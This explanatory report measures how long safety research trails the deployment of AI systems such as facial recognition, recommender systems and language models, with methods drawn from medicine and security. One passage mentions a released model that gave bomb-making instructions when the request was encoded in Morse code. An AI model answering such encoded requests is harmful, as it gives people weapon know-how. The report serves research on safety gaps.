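# How long safety research trails the deployment of AI systems

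## What is the delay between deployment and safety research, and why does it matter?

In January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, used facial recognition on the crowd at the Super Bowl. The best-known study of bias in commercial face analysis, by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, appeared 17 years later, in 2018.

The delay between deployment and safety research is the time from when a company or public authority starts using an AI system to when someone publishes a study of the harm it causes. Many AI systems have had such a delay. It can also be negative, when researchers study a harm before anyone deploys a system that causes it. The length of the delay matters because people live with the system's errors in the meantime, and because legislators and developers often want evidence before they change anything.

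The cases in this report come from four technologies. Facial recognition compares a face in a photograph or video with stored faces to identify the person, while face analysis estimates traits such as gender or age. A recommender system picks and ranks the videos, posts or products each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will watch, click on or buy. Machine translation turns text or speech in one language into another. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

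### What counts as deployment and as safety research

Deployment means the use of a system on people, or by customers, outside the organisation that built it. This includes a police trial on a stadium crowd but not a laboratory demonstration. An audit is a test of a deployed system by people who did not build it, such as Buolamwini and Gebru's test of companies' products.

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The main public databases of incidents rely on formal documents or press reports, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts leave out unreported events, and they rise when reporting improves as well as when harm increases.

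Safety research here means published work that identifies, measures or reduces harm from an AI system, including work on ethics, bias, privacy and misuse. Many researchers use "AI safety" more narrowly, for work on keeping very capable systems from escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon, and call work on discrimination and privacy "AI ethics". Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrow definition of this kind and had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, held between 2020 and 2025, by title and abstract. The model labelled 2,182 papers as safety and 4,226 as ethics. About 200 of the ethics papers (4.9%) used evidence from audits, compared with fewer than a dozen of the safety papers (0.4%). About 78% of the ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of the safety abstracts.

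Part of that contrast follows from the definitions, since Silva defined the ethics class as research on harms to people and groups. These definitions make it harder to date research, because a search limited to papers with a safety label would miss nearly all the audits, as well as Buolamwini and Gebru. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws the line elsewhere, counting as "safety and reliability" any research that identifies or reduces harm from AI, before or after release. This report also counts ethics and safety work together, because a camera that misidentifies a traveller causes the same harm wherever the research on it is published.

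### Cultural lag and the dilemma of control

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named the tendency of institutions to trail technology "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture (tools, factories, goods) from adaptive culture, the laws and customs through which people adjust to material things. He argued that in modern societies material culture usually changes first, and people are poorly adapted to it until their laws and customs change too.

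His worked example was industrial accidents. Under the old common law, an injured American worker had to sue the employer for negligence. This rule did little harm when tools were simple and accidents were few, but it served railway and factory workers badly, because an employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job or that a fellow worker was at fault. Workmen's compensation laws, under which injured workers are paid almost automatically, suited industrial work better.

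Ogburn needed a start date and an end date to measure the lag. The end was fairly easy to find, because no state had a compensation law in force before 1910 and 22 had one by 1915. The start was harder, because nobody had counted the early accidents. He applied a fatality rate from the 1910s, about one per thousand, to the 3.5 million men in industrial occupations at the 1870 census and got 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought was enough to have justified a law. From this and other signs of industrial growth, he placed the start between 1850 and 1870 and put the lag at about half a century. If the same accident rates held throughout, some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. Germany and Austria had passed compensation laws in the 1880s, which suggests that the lag depended as much on the country as on the machines.

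The starting date is the weak point in measuring cultural lag, because Ogburn had to decide when a law *ought* to have come. The sociologist C. Wright Mills objected in 1959 that talk of cultural lag disguises such judgments as statements about time. His objection applies less to the delay between deployment and research, because a system going into use and a paper appearing are both events, though someone still has to choose which use and which paper to count.

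In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge explained why adjusting a technology is hard even for people who want to do it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology, and that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. While the design is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) quotes from his book. Collingridge's example was the automobile, which its makers could have altered easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Everyone now knows about these problems, but too much else depends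 on the car for it to be changed easily.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Safety research is one of the main ways to discover such mistakes. Even a fault that an engineer could fix in an afternoon remains until somebody finds it.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some of the foresight Collingridge ruled out. No one in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring smog without anticipating it. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because effects can be partly predictable. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects far better than their predecessors could forecast those of the petrol car.

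*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mainly about environmental and safety regulation, argues that foresight is sometimes possible because new technologies often do harm through old mechanisms. For example, a new engine still burns fuel, and chemists already understand the exhaust. According to the article, risks are harder to foresee when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation or when they come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. Recommender systems and language models fit that description well, and better than facial recognition, which does one narrow job.

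### Why the evidence comes late

Someone has to get data and run a study to learn the effects of a feed that shows every user something different, because those effects aren't publicly visible the way smog is. Collingridge's account leaves out this step. It describes the consequences of a technology as becoming apparent with time, as though use alone would reveal them.

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that science as now organised cannot do this in time. Amy Orben is a psychologist at Cambridge, J. Nathan Matias leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, and their article appeared in the journal *Science*. They describe a cycle, which a summary by the University of Cambridge sets out in order:

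1. Technology companies release products to millions or billions of people and look for harms afterwards. They put too little money into safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists at universities and charities.
2. Those scientists have a fraction of the companies' resources, and the companies obstruct their access to data.
3. Good causal evidence therefore does not arrive when policymakers need it. The products meanwhile change daily or weekly, so a study can be out of date before its authors finish it.
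4. Without evidence, governments struggle to regulate, and companies cite the gaps in the science as a reason to hold off.
5. Weak regulation lets companies off the hook and gives them less reason to pay for safety research, which returns the cycle to its start.

Some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial money to safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, and have also declined to fund the studies that would produce it.

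Orben and Matias begin with the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest named "the negative effects of online content" as one of the causes, while scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies do harm. According to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her final months. *Bad If True* also explains that when products are personalised, laboratory tests and population surveys can easily miss a serious harm to a small group, because most users never see what that group sees.

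The cycle may not fully describe AI, because the argument for it draws heavily on social media and young people's mental health. The argument also concerns causes and does not measure the delay. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, Strauss and colleagues have figures relevant to some of the steps. They examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities. The companies produced 383 of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for this work than any of the universities, so these firms do not leave safety research to outsiders.

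The papers do support Orben and Matias on what the companies study. Company research increasingly concerns models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or liability for false output. The companies also hold the records that outsiders would need, including logs of users' conversations and internal reports of failures. The last link in the cycle, from weak regulation back to low spending, is the hardest to check because firms seldom publish what they spend on safety.

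### Harms that appear only in use

Some of the delay would remain even with ample funding and full disclosure, because certain harms do not exist until many people use a system. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that many effects of technology in general appear only after people have deployed it at scale and changed their behaviour around it. Strauss and colleagues, who want more research on deployed systems, give reasons specific to language models: the output varies with the prompt and the setting, the effects of repeated use build up, and other companies connect the model to their own software, sometimes without the safeguards in the developer's own app. For example, a study of how a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot affects a teenager takes at least a year.

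Tests before release also miss flaws that they could have found. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request came in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. Unlike in the teenager's case, a tester could have found this flaw on the first day by trying Morse code, but there was an enormous number of things to try. The same problem continues after release. *Move Fast and Mend Things* observes that there are more places where harm could arise than any research group or product team can investigate in depth.

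A delay of zero is therefore too strict a standard for many harms, but this justifies only the time a harm takes to develop and a study takes to run. Researchers can compare a face-analysis program's error rates on lighter and darker skin without waiting for seventeen years of use, even allowing for how much the products changed between 2001 and 2018. They need only labelled photographs and access to the program. Where a harm was testable from the start, the delay needs another explanation. It may be the shortage of money and data that Orben and Matias describe, or that nobody with the means to test thought of looking.

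Telling these explanations apart requires measurements of the delay between deployment and safety research, and few people have made any. The closest large study, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), measures a different lag. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law, and compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time. For the 12,668 papers in that comparison, the median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the gap between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The result shows that published evaluations tend to describe outdated systems, but it measures capability rather than time and doesn't show when any harm was first studied.

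No published study appears to measure the delay for facial recognition, recommender systems, machine translation and language models together. Many of the intervals below are therefore the difference between the recorded dates of a deployment and a piece of research.

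## How can the delay be defined and calculated?

Health researchers often say that a finding takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found three estimates of 17 years, each measuring something different. The first covered the time from original research to its use in practice. It was a sum of averages from separate studies, one of which gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range makes the total 17 to 23 years. The second covered the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. For the third, researchers traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers.

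The Super Bowl trial in Tampa and Buolamwini and Gebru's study are also 17 years apart, by coincidence, and this interval depends just as much on the choice of dates. It starts with one trial on one crowd and ends with the best-known study of bias, which may not be the first. The technologies also differ, since the police used facial recognition and Buolamwini and Gebru tested face analysis. Someone could defend other dates that give a much shorter or longer delay.

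### Choosing the two dates

A delay needs a start date and an end date, and there are several candidates for each.

| Date | What happens | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Start:* first sale | A customer buys or licenses the system | Outsiders could have tested it from here on | The system may not have affected anyone yet |
| *Start:* first public deployment | An organisation first uses the system on people | Harm becomes possible | It may be a brief trial on few people |
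| *Start:* wide use | The system reaches millions of people or becomes routine in institutions | Most of the harm comes after this date | Someone has to choose the threshold |
| *End:* first warning | Someone argues in public that the system could do a particular harm, with or without data | People had a reason to look from here on | A warning is cheap to make and may be vague or wrong |
| *End:* first measurement | Someone publishes an empirical test of the harm in a system of the deployed kind | Evidence replaces argument | The study may be small, or nobody may read it |
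| *End:* sustained research | The tenth study that measures the harm appears | One stray paper cannot decide the result | The number ten is arbitrary, and the count depends on the search |
| *End:* first fix | The developer changes the deployed system in response to the harm | People are better protected | Companies often don't document their changes or the reasons for them |

The choice of start and end events can determine whether the delay is positive or negative. Suppose a company first sells a system in 2010, a city first uses it on the public in 2012, and it comes into wide use in 2016. A critic warns about it in 2011, the first measurement appears in 2015, and the tenth study appears in 2019. The delay is nine years from first sale to the tenth study, three years from first public use to first measurement, and minus five years from wide use to first warning.

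In medicine, the possible end dates can be years apart. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched the medical literature and regulators' records for the years when each product was launched, when the adverse reaction was first reported and when the product was first withdrawn in any country. The median time was 8 years from launch to first report, 18 years from launch to withdrawal and 6 years from first report to withdrawal. (The medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole.) For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4, 10 and 3 years, respectively.

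When the first report about a drug came sooner, the time from report to withdrawal was no shorter. The timing of the first report alone therefore gives little idea of how long patients kept taking the drug. For robots and other AI systems that act physically, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) similarly proposes measuring how long reports take to arrive separately from how long institutions take to respond.

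Developers keep replacing software with new versions, which makes the delay harder to define than it is for most medicines. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models and calculated how long before publication the newest model in each had been released. By 2026, 97% of the publications whose model had an identifiable successor appeared after that successor's release. If the delay were measured from the release of each new version, the version in current use would nearly always count as unstudied, even where an older study still applied to it. Measuring only from the first version's release would make research on voice imitation seem years late for a chatbot that gained a voice this year. The sensible compromise is to restart the measurement only when a new version can cause a harm that earlier versions could not.

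### The delay to the k-th study

Once the dates are fixed, the basic calculation is a subtraction:

Lₖ = Rₖ − D

The delay Lₖ is the time from the deployment date, D, to the date of the k-th study that measures the harm, Rₖ. L₁ is the delay to first measurement, and L₁₀ is the delay to sustained research. The difference between them shows how quickly other researchers followed the first.

Security researchers have used this kind of measure on ordinary software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) dated the first few publicly disclosed flaws that an attacker could exploit in 700 releases of 38 popular packages, including operating systems and web browsers. The median time from release to the first flaw was 110 days, with a range from one day to more than three years. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait from the first to the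 second, and the median ratio between the two waits was 1.54. One might expect the opposite, since the easiest flaws are still there to find when software is released.

Clark and colleagues attribute this to the time people need to learn a new system before they can break it. Releases that reused old code had shorter waits, which fits this explanation. The same pattern could occur in research on AI harms, because the first team has to devise a test and gain access to the system, while later teams can copy the method.

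Very serious drug reactions seem to follow a similar course. According to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified*, the first paper on such a reaction appeared a median of 7.5 years after the drug's approval, and a second report a median of 2 years after the first. The second median is doubtful because the reported interquartile range (5 to 13 years) does not contain it. Five drugs never had a second report because their makers had withdrawn them from the market. L₁₀ may therefore never be reached for a harm that ends quickly, and its absence does not show that researchers neglected the harm.

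R can mean several dates, since a paper may circulate as a preprint, a version its authors post before peer review, long before a journal publishes it. Gabashvili splits a model's age at publication into its age when the journal received the manuscript and the time the journal then took. Among articles with usable records that were published after a successor to the model they studied had appeared, 80.6% were already a model behind when the journal received them. Preprints covered models 109 days younger than those in newly submitted journal manuscripts, after adjustment for the year and the source of the records. Most of the ageing in these papers thus happened before peer review began. The date of first public posting is the better choice for R because people can act on a finding from then on.

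#### A first paper that nobody read

A single obscure paper is enough to end L₁, even if it changed nothing. Such papers are common. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) examined papers that went almost unnoticed for years before others took them up, and found that the time from publication to the first patent citing them ranged from 1 to 30 years. One study that Morris and colleagues reviewed found that a paper introducing a new statistical technique to medicine took four to six years to receive 25 citations, while an article explaining such a technique could receive 500 in the same period.

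If nobody read the first paper, it protected no one, and L₁ on its own makes the field look more responsive than it was. L₁ is still useful because it dates the point at which someone managed to measure the harm with the money, data and methods available. If a paper from the second year after deployment went unread until the ninth, the obstacle in those seven years was lack of attention, and more funding for new studies might not have helped. L₁₀ mostly avoids the problem of unread papers, since ten teams seldom measure the same harm without anybody noticing. A citation threshold is an alternative, but papers are cited for many reasons, and a much-cited paper may still have had no effect on the product.

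#### When research comes first

Delays can also be negative in computer security, where one established measure is the average time from the release of a patch for a software flaw to the first attack that exploits the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the latest figure at an estimated −7 days, which means that the first attack comes, on average, a week before the patch is released. Unlike in security, a negative delay between deployment and safety research is good, because it means that someone measured the harm before the public was exposed to it.

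Negative delays make averages misleading. If researchers studied one harm six years before deployment and another six years after, the mean delay is zero, even though people exposed to the second harm waited six years for research on it. A clearer summary gives the share of harms with a negative delay, then the distribution of delays for the rest.

Each negative delay also needs checking. A test on a laboratory prototype does not count as a first measurement unless the deployed system is of the same kind. Some negative delays are artefacts of the records. Gabashvili found manuscripts that a journal had apparently received before the tested model was released. She set them aside when splitting the models' ages, since the researchers might have added a newer model during revision or the dates might be wrong.

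### Harms that nobody has studied yet

The subtraction only works for harms that someone has studied. Suppose a list contains six harms. Researchers measured four of them, one each at 1, 2, 4 and 7 years after deployment. The other two were still unmeasured when the data ended, 3 years after deployment for one and 6 years for the other.

The median of the four known delays is 3 years. This is too low because it leaves out two harms whose delays are certainly more than 3 years and more than 6 years. Statisticians call such delays censored, meaning that they are known only to exceed some number. Counting both harms as if researchers had studied them on the last day of the data raises the median to 3.5 years, which is still too low.

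The standard way to use censored cases is an estimate that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It gives S(t), the estimated share of harms still unstudied t years after deployment:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all times tᵢ up to t

At each time tᵢ when researchers first study one or more harms, dᵢ is the number they first study, and nᵢ is the number that were unstudied and under observation just before. The chance that a harm stops being unstudied at tᵢ is dᵢ/nᵢ, so the chance that it remains unstudied is 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ. Multiplying the values of 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ up to a given time gives the share of harms still unstudied at that time. The calculation for the six harms follows.

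| Years after deployment | Unstudied and under observation (n) | Newly studied (d) | Factor (1 − d/n) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 3 (data end for one harm) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| 6 (data end for one harm) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median delay is the first time at which S(t) is one half or less, which here is 4 years. The harm that drops out at 3 years is counted in the first two rows, then removed because nothing more is known about it. Leaving it out of those rows would have made research look faster. A harm with a negative delay counts as studied at time zero, so if researchers had measured four harms out of ten before deployment, the curve would start at 0.6 instead of 1.

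Six cases are far too few for a precise estimate. The usual standard error of S at four years is about 0.22, so the true share still unstudied could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly nine tenths. The method also assumes that censored harms are no different from others that have gone unstudied for equally long. That assumption fails if, for example, the newest harms attract researchers fastest.

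#### How the method works for medicines

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, used the Kaplan–Meier estimate to study a similar delay: how long a prescription drug is on sale before a serious danger is discovered. They included all 548 new drugs of the relevant kinds that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1975 to 1999, and measured the time from each drug's approval.

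The researchers measured the time until a drug gained a new "black box" warning, a prominent notice of serious risk, or left the market for safety reasons. To find the warnings, they searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, the standard American compilation of drug labels. They excluded warnings already present when a drug first appeared in the book, since those dangers were already known. They treated drugs that had reached neither end point as censored cases.

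By the end of the study, 56 of the drugs (10.2%) had gained a warning or been withdrawn. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 20% over 25 years. The simple percentage is lower because it treats a drug approved in 1999 as if it had been observed for as long as one approved in 1975. Half of the changes came within 7 years of a drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals within 2 years.

Later studies of medicines also show how much the choice of end date matters. Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 (Medical Xpress, 2017). They counted the FDA's safety announcements as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals, and 32% of the products had at least one such event. The median time to the first was 4.2 years. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also included ordinary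 additions to the warnings on the label. On that count, 69.2% of 52 cancer drugs had a safety action, with a median time of 2.2 years.

Much of the difference comes from the definition, although cancer drugs with accelerated approval may well carry more unknown risks than other medicines. Only 6 of the 52 cancer drugs gained a new boxed warning and 2 were withdrawn for safety, so at most 15% had either outcome, which is fairly close to Lasser and colleagues' raw figure. A broad definition of safety research would shorten the measured delay for AI in the same way.

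The 4.2-year figure also describes only the third of products that had a safety event. There is no median time to an event for all 222 products, because more than half never had one. Onakpoya and colleagues' figures have a similar limit, because their review included only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. This selection also makes delays for recent launches look shorter than they are.

An estimate for AI faces a harder problem than any of these, because there is no complete list of the harms that AI systems cause. Lasser and colleagues had a complete list of approved drugs, including the ones that never caused trouble. A harm that nobody has noticed cannot appear on any list, even as a censored case, so Kaplan–Meier estimates of the delay for AI are likely to be too short. Incident records help somewhat, because they can include a harm before any researcher has studied it.

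### Counting people as well as years

A year of delay matters more for a system with a hundred million users than for one with a thousand. Exposure takes this into account by adding up the use that accumulates before the research appears:

E = ∫ u(t) dt, from t = D to t = R₁

Here u(t) is the number of people the system affects at time t, and the result is in person-years. For facial recognition, u should count the people whose faces the cameras scan, who greatly outnumber the officers operating the system.

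If a chatbot has a steady 100 million users and researchers study its harm after one year, the exposure is 100 million person-years. If immigration offices use a translation tool on a steady 200,000 people and researchers take ten years to study it, the exposure is 2 million person-years. The delay for the chatbot is a tenth as long, but the exposure is fifty times as large.

Late research leads to even more exposure when a system's user base is growing. If a system starts with a million users and the number doubles every year, about 22 million person-years accumulate in the first four years and another 23 million in the fifth, so extending the delay from four years to five more than doubles the exposure. However, person-years measure only use. A year of slightly worse film recommendations counts the same as a year at risk of wrongful arrest, so the measure is best for comparing harms of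 similar gravity.

Medicine offers a warning and a precedent for AI. Lasser and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of five drugs withdrawn between September 1997 and September 1998, and three of the five had been on the market for less than two years.

American law once required the FDA to analyse a drug's safety, generally 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later, according to the agency's *Drug and Biologics Safety Surveillance Best Practice Statement*. Congress dropped this rule in December 2016. The FDA considered the reviews largely redundant, and many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users. Applied to AI, the rule would have had a serious flaw, because a chatbot that gained ten million users in its first week would still have waited 18 months for its review. A rule meant to limit exposure would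 have to require a review at whichever threshold was reached first.

### Comparing whole series

The measures described so far track one harm at a time. Two others use yearly totals for a whole technology, which are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

One way to define the delay is as the number of years from deployment until safety papers reach a set share of all papers on the technology. If s(t) is the number of safety papers in year t divided by the number of all papers, and q is the chosen share, the delay is the first year with s(t) ≥ q, minus the year of deployment. *Brainrot* (2026) gives such figures for leading AI conferences. Safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022, or 9% of the total, to more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. If the share rose evenly, it reached a threshold of 10% in about 2023. It had not reached 15% by 2025, so with that threshold the field is a censored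 case.

The choice between a 10% and a 15% threshold is arbitrary. The share also depends on how many other papers are published. The number of safety papers more than tripled in three years, but their share grew by only a third because the conferences published many more papers overall. A boom in unrelated research can therefore delay the year in which the share reaches the threshold, even when work on harms is growing fast.

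The second measure compares a yearly series of deployments, x, with a yearly series of safety publications, y. The analyst slides one series along the other and calculates the correlation at each shift τ:

c(τ) = corr(x(t), y(t + τ))

The estimated delay is the lag τ with the highest correlation, c(τ). If publications in each year resemble deployments four years earlier, c(τ) should peak at τ = 4.

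Estimating the delay by finding the shift with the highest correlation fails when both series rise steadily. If deployments grow by ten a year and papers by five, for example, the correlation is exactly 1 at every shift, so no delay stands out. Series without a steady trend can also produce misleading correlations, as the statistician Udny Yule found with random walks, in which each value equals the last plus a random step.

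Long, unrelated random walks can appear correlated, as Xie and Zhu (2026) show in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*. The ordinary correlation between them has a variance of about 0.241, or a standard deviation of 0.49, so a value of 0.5 in either direction is unremarkable. Lengthening the series does not reduce this spread, and correlating ranks instead of values reduces it only partly. With 2,000 observations, a correlation above 0.044 counts as significant on a standard rank test (Spearman's), and as the series lengthen, the test becomes almost certain to find a relationship that isn't there.

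The remedy is to remove the trend from both series first, then test whether years when deployment was high relative to its trend tend to precede years when research was high relative to its own. The simplest way is to correlate year-on-year changes. *Temporal correlation between malaria and rainfall in Sri Lanka* describes a stricter procedure called pre-whitening. The analyst fits a model that predicts each month's rainfall from earlier months and keeps only the prediction errors. The analyst then applies the same model to the malaria series and looks for the time shift at which the two sets of errors match best.

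Detrending removes the long-term rise, which with AI is much of what we would like to explain. *Potential for early warning of viral influenza activity in the community* used this method to compare flu diagnoses in emergency departments with laboratory results, but could not use it on the longer-term trends and had to compare those by eye.

The series are also short. With twenty yearly values, shifting one series by five years leaves fifteen overlapping pairs, and a correlation then has to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance under the usual two-standard-error rule. An analyst who tries ten shifts and keeps the highest correlation will exceed that threshold by luck fairly often. Most of the relevant series for AI cover a couple of decades at most, so it is sounder to measure the delay from individually dated harms.

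## Which records date deployments, incidents and research, and how reliable are they?

The dates for each harm come from records of deployments and research. Incident reports also help, since an incident proves that the system was in use by that day. Hardly anyone keeps these records to measure the delay, and their errors tend to bias the estimate in a particular direction. The delay looks longer than it was if the deployment date is too early or the research date is too late, and shorter if the errors are reversed.

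### Deployment records

No general register records when AI systems first went into use, so the dates come from documents written for other purposes.

| Record | Date it gives | Usual problem | Effect on the measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | When the customer signs | Use may start months later, or never | Too long |
| Press release | When the company makes its announcement | The product may not be available yet, or only to a few people | Too long |
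| Archived web page | When an archive first copied the page | The page may have been online for months already | Too short |
| Model release list | The day its compiler chose | Versions, countries and means of access have different dates | Either way |

A contract and an archived page are most useful together. If a police force signed a contract for a system in March and an archive copied a page about its use in November, the force probably first used it within those eight months, unless it had a free trial before signing. An eight-month range is precise enough to measure a delay of ten years but not one of six months.

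Some systems have no usable record of when they were deployed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm began to affect decisions, so any delay measured from that point relies on a guessed start date.

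Release dates are better recorded for language models than for most systems because developers announce them. But one model can have several deployment dates, because it may be released later in some places than in others. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all. The share for the UK was 7%. For Meta's releases, the shares were about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

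Of the top-ranked models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the longest wait in the EU. People there got the web app 71 days after Americans did, but developers could connect their own software to the model on the same day as in the US. The delay to first measurement should be counted from that day, because European researchers could have tested the model then. Exposure through the app began 71 days later.

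GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. Features that handle images, sound or live video seem to have met more obstacles than text. A single worldwide release date is therefore least reliable for features such as a new voice mode, which can bring new harms and so restart the measurement of the lag.

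In the first five months of 2026, no public release reached the EU or UK late, but companies gave a few models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. These limited releases count as deployments because outside customers use the models, but most independent researchers cannot test them. A research delay measured from such a release will include a period when an audit was nearly impossible.

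Release lists can also disagree by a day or two. This rarely matters when calculating the time between two events, but it can matter a great deal when an analysis uses a cut-off. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each tested model with a stronger one from the same family released within 90 days of it. Their list put GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo exactly 90 days apart, and 2,588 of the 4,014 papers in the analysis relied on that pair. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which puts the pair over the limit. Using OpenAI's date reduced the median gap from 12.63 to 8.54 points on the capabilities index.

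### Incident records

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) rely mainly on the news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that members of the public can submit incident reports, which editors review. In March 2025 the AI Incident Database had 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, from 1 to 58 per incident.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates this work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups with AI-related tags into incidents, where an AI system led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could have; and unrelated events. Before November 2024 the monitor used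 older machine-learning methods, and the OECD has been relabelling earlier entries to match.

The choice of database strongly affects which incidents a study includes. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor's 86% share probably reflects its automated collection more than where the harm occurred. Because the researchers removed duplicates, the 47 is not a full count of the child-related cases in the AI Incident Database.

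#### The date of an event and the date of its report

In Jiao and colleagues' data, the OECD entries have full dates, while the rest have only a year, or in one case a range of years. The researchers therefore analysed trends by year. Yearly dates are too coarse to measure short delays, since an incident in 2023 and a study in 2024 could be anywhere from one day to almost two years apart.

The OECD's full dates may be less exact than they look. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a family sued a company two years after a death, the monitor could record coverage of the lawsuit as a new event with a new date.

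In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to date an incident by the harmful event or, in a long-running case, by when harm first occurred. If editors cannot establish either date, they may use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, and failing that, the first public report of the harm. The last resort is the publication date of the article they are working from. These substitute dates all fall after the harm began, sometimes by years.

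The rules work better for some harms than others. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. That event has a date and a time. They also describe a 14-year-old who formed an attachment to a chatbot character over several months and then died by suicide. There is no date for when the attachment became harmful, only for his death.

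It is therefore safest to treat an incident's recorded date as the latest date on which the system could have entered use and the harm could have begun. An analyst who uses it in place of an unknown deployment date will underestimate the delay between deployment and research.

#### Harms that never become incidents

Missing harms are a bigger problem than late dates. Paeth and colleagues single out effects that are spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them, with recommender systems as their main example. In 2024 they wrote that the database did index such harms, but that these were the hardest to analyse. The 2026 guide excludes aggregate claims unless they describe a bounded episode or can be traced to identifiable events. It also treats a study that finds a pattern without specific victims as an "issue", not an incident.

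Machine translation poses a different problem, because one system can make the same mistake for many people. The AI Incident Database can link these repeats as "variants" of a known incident, but few users are likely to report an offensive or biased translation. The OECD's monitor starts from stories with AI-related tags, so it may miss a story about a bad translation if the coverage doesn't connect it with AI.

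These gaps, like the harms that nobody has noticed, probably make the estimated delay too short. A new study can also make news itself, so the databases may include too many harms that researchers were quick to study. MIT's incident tracker is not an independent check, because it uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database.

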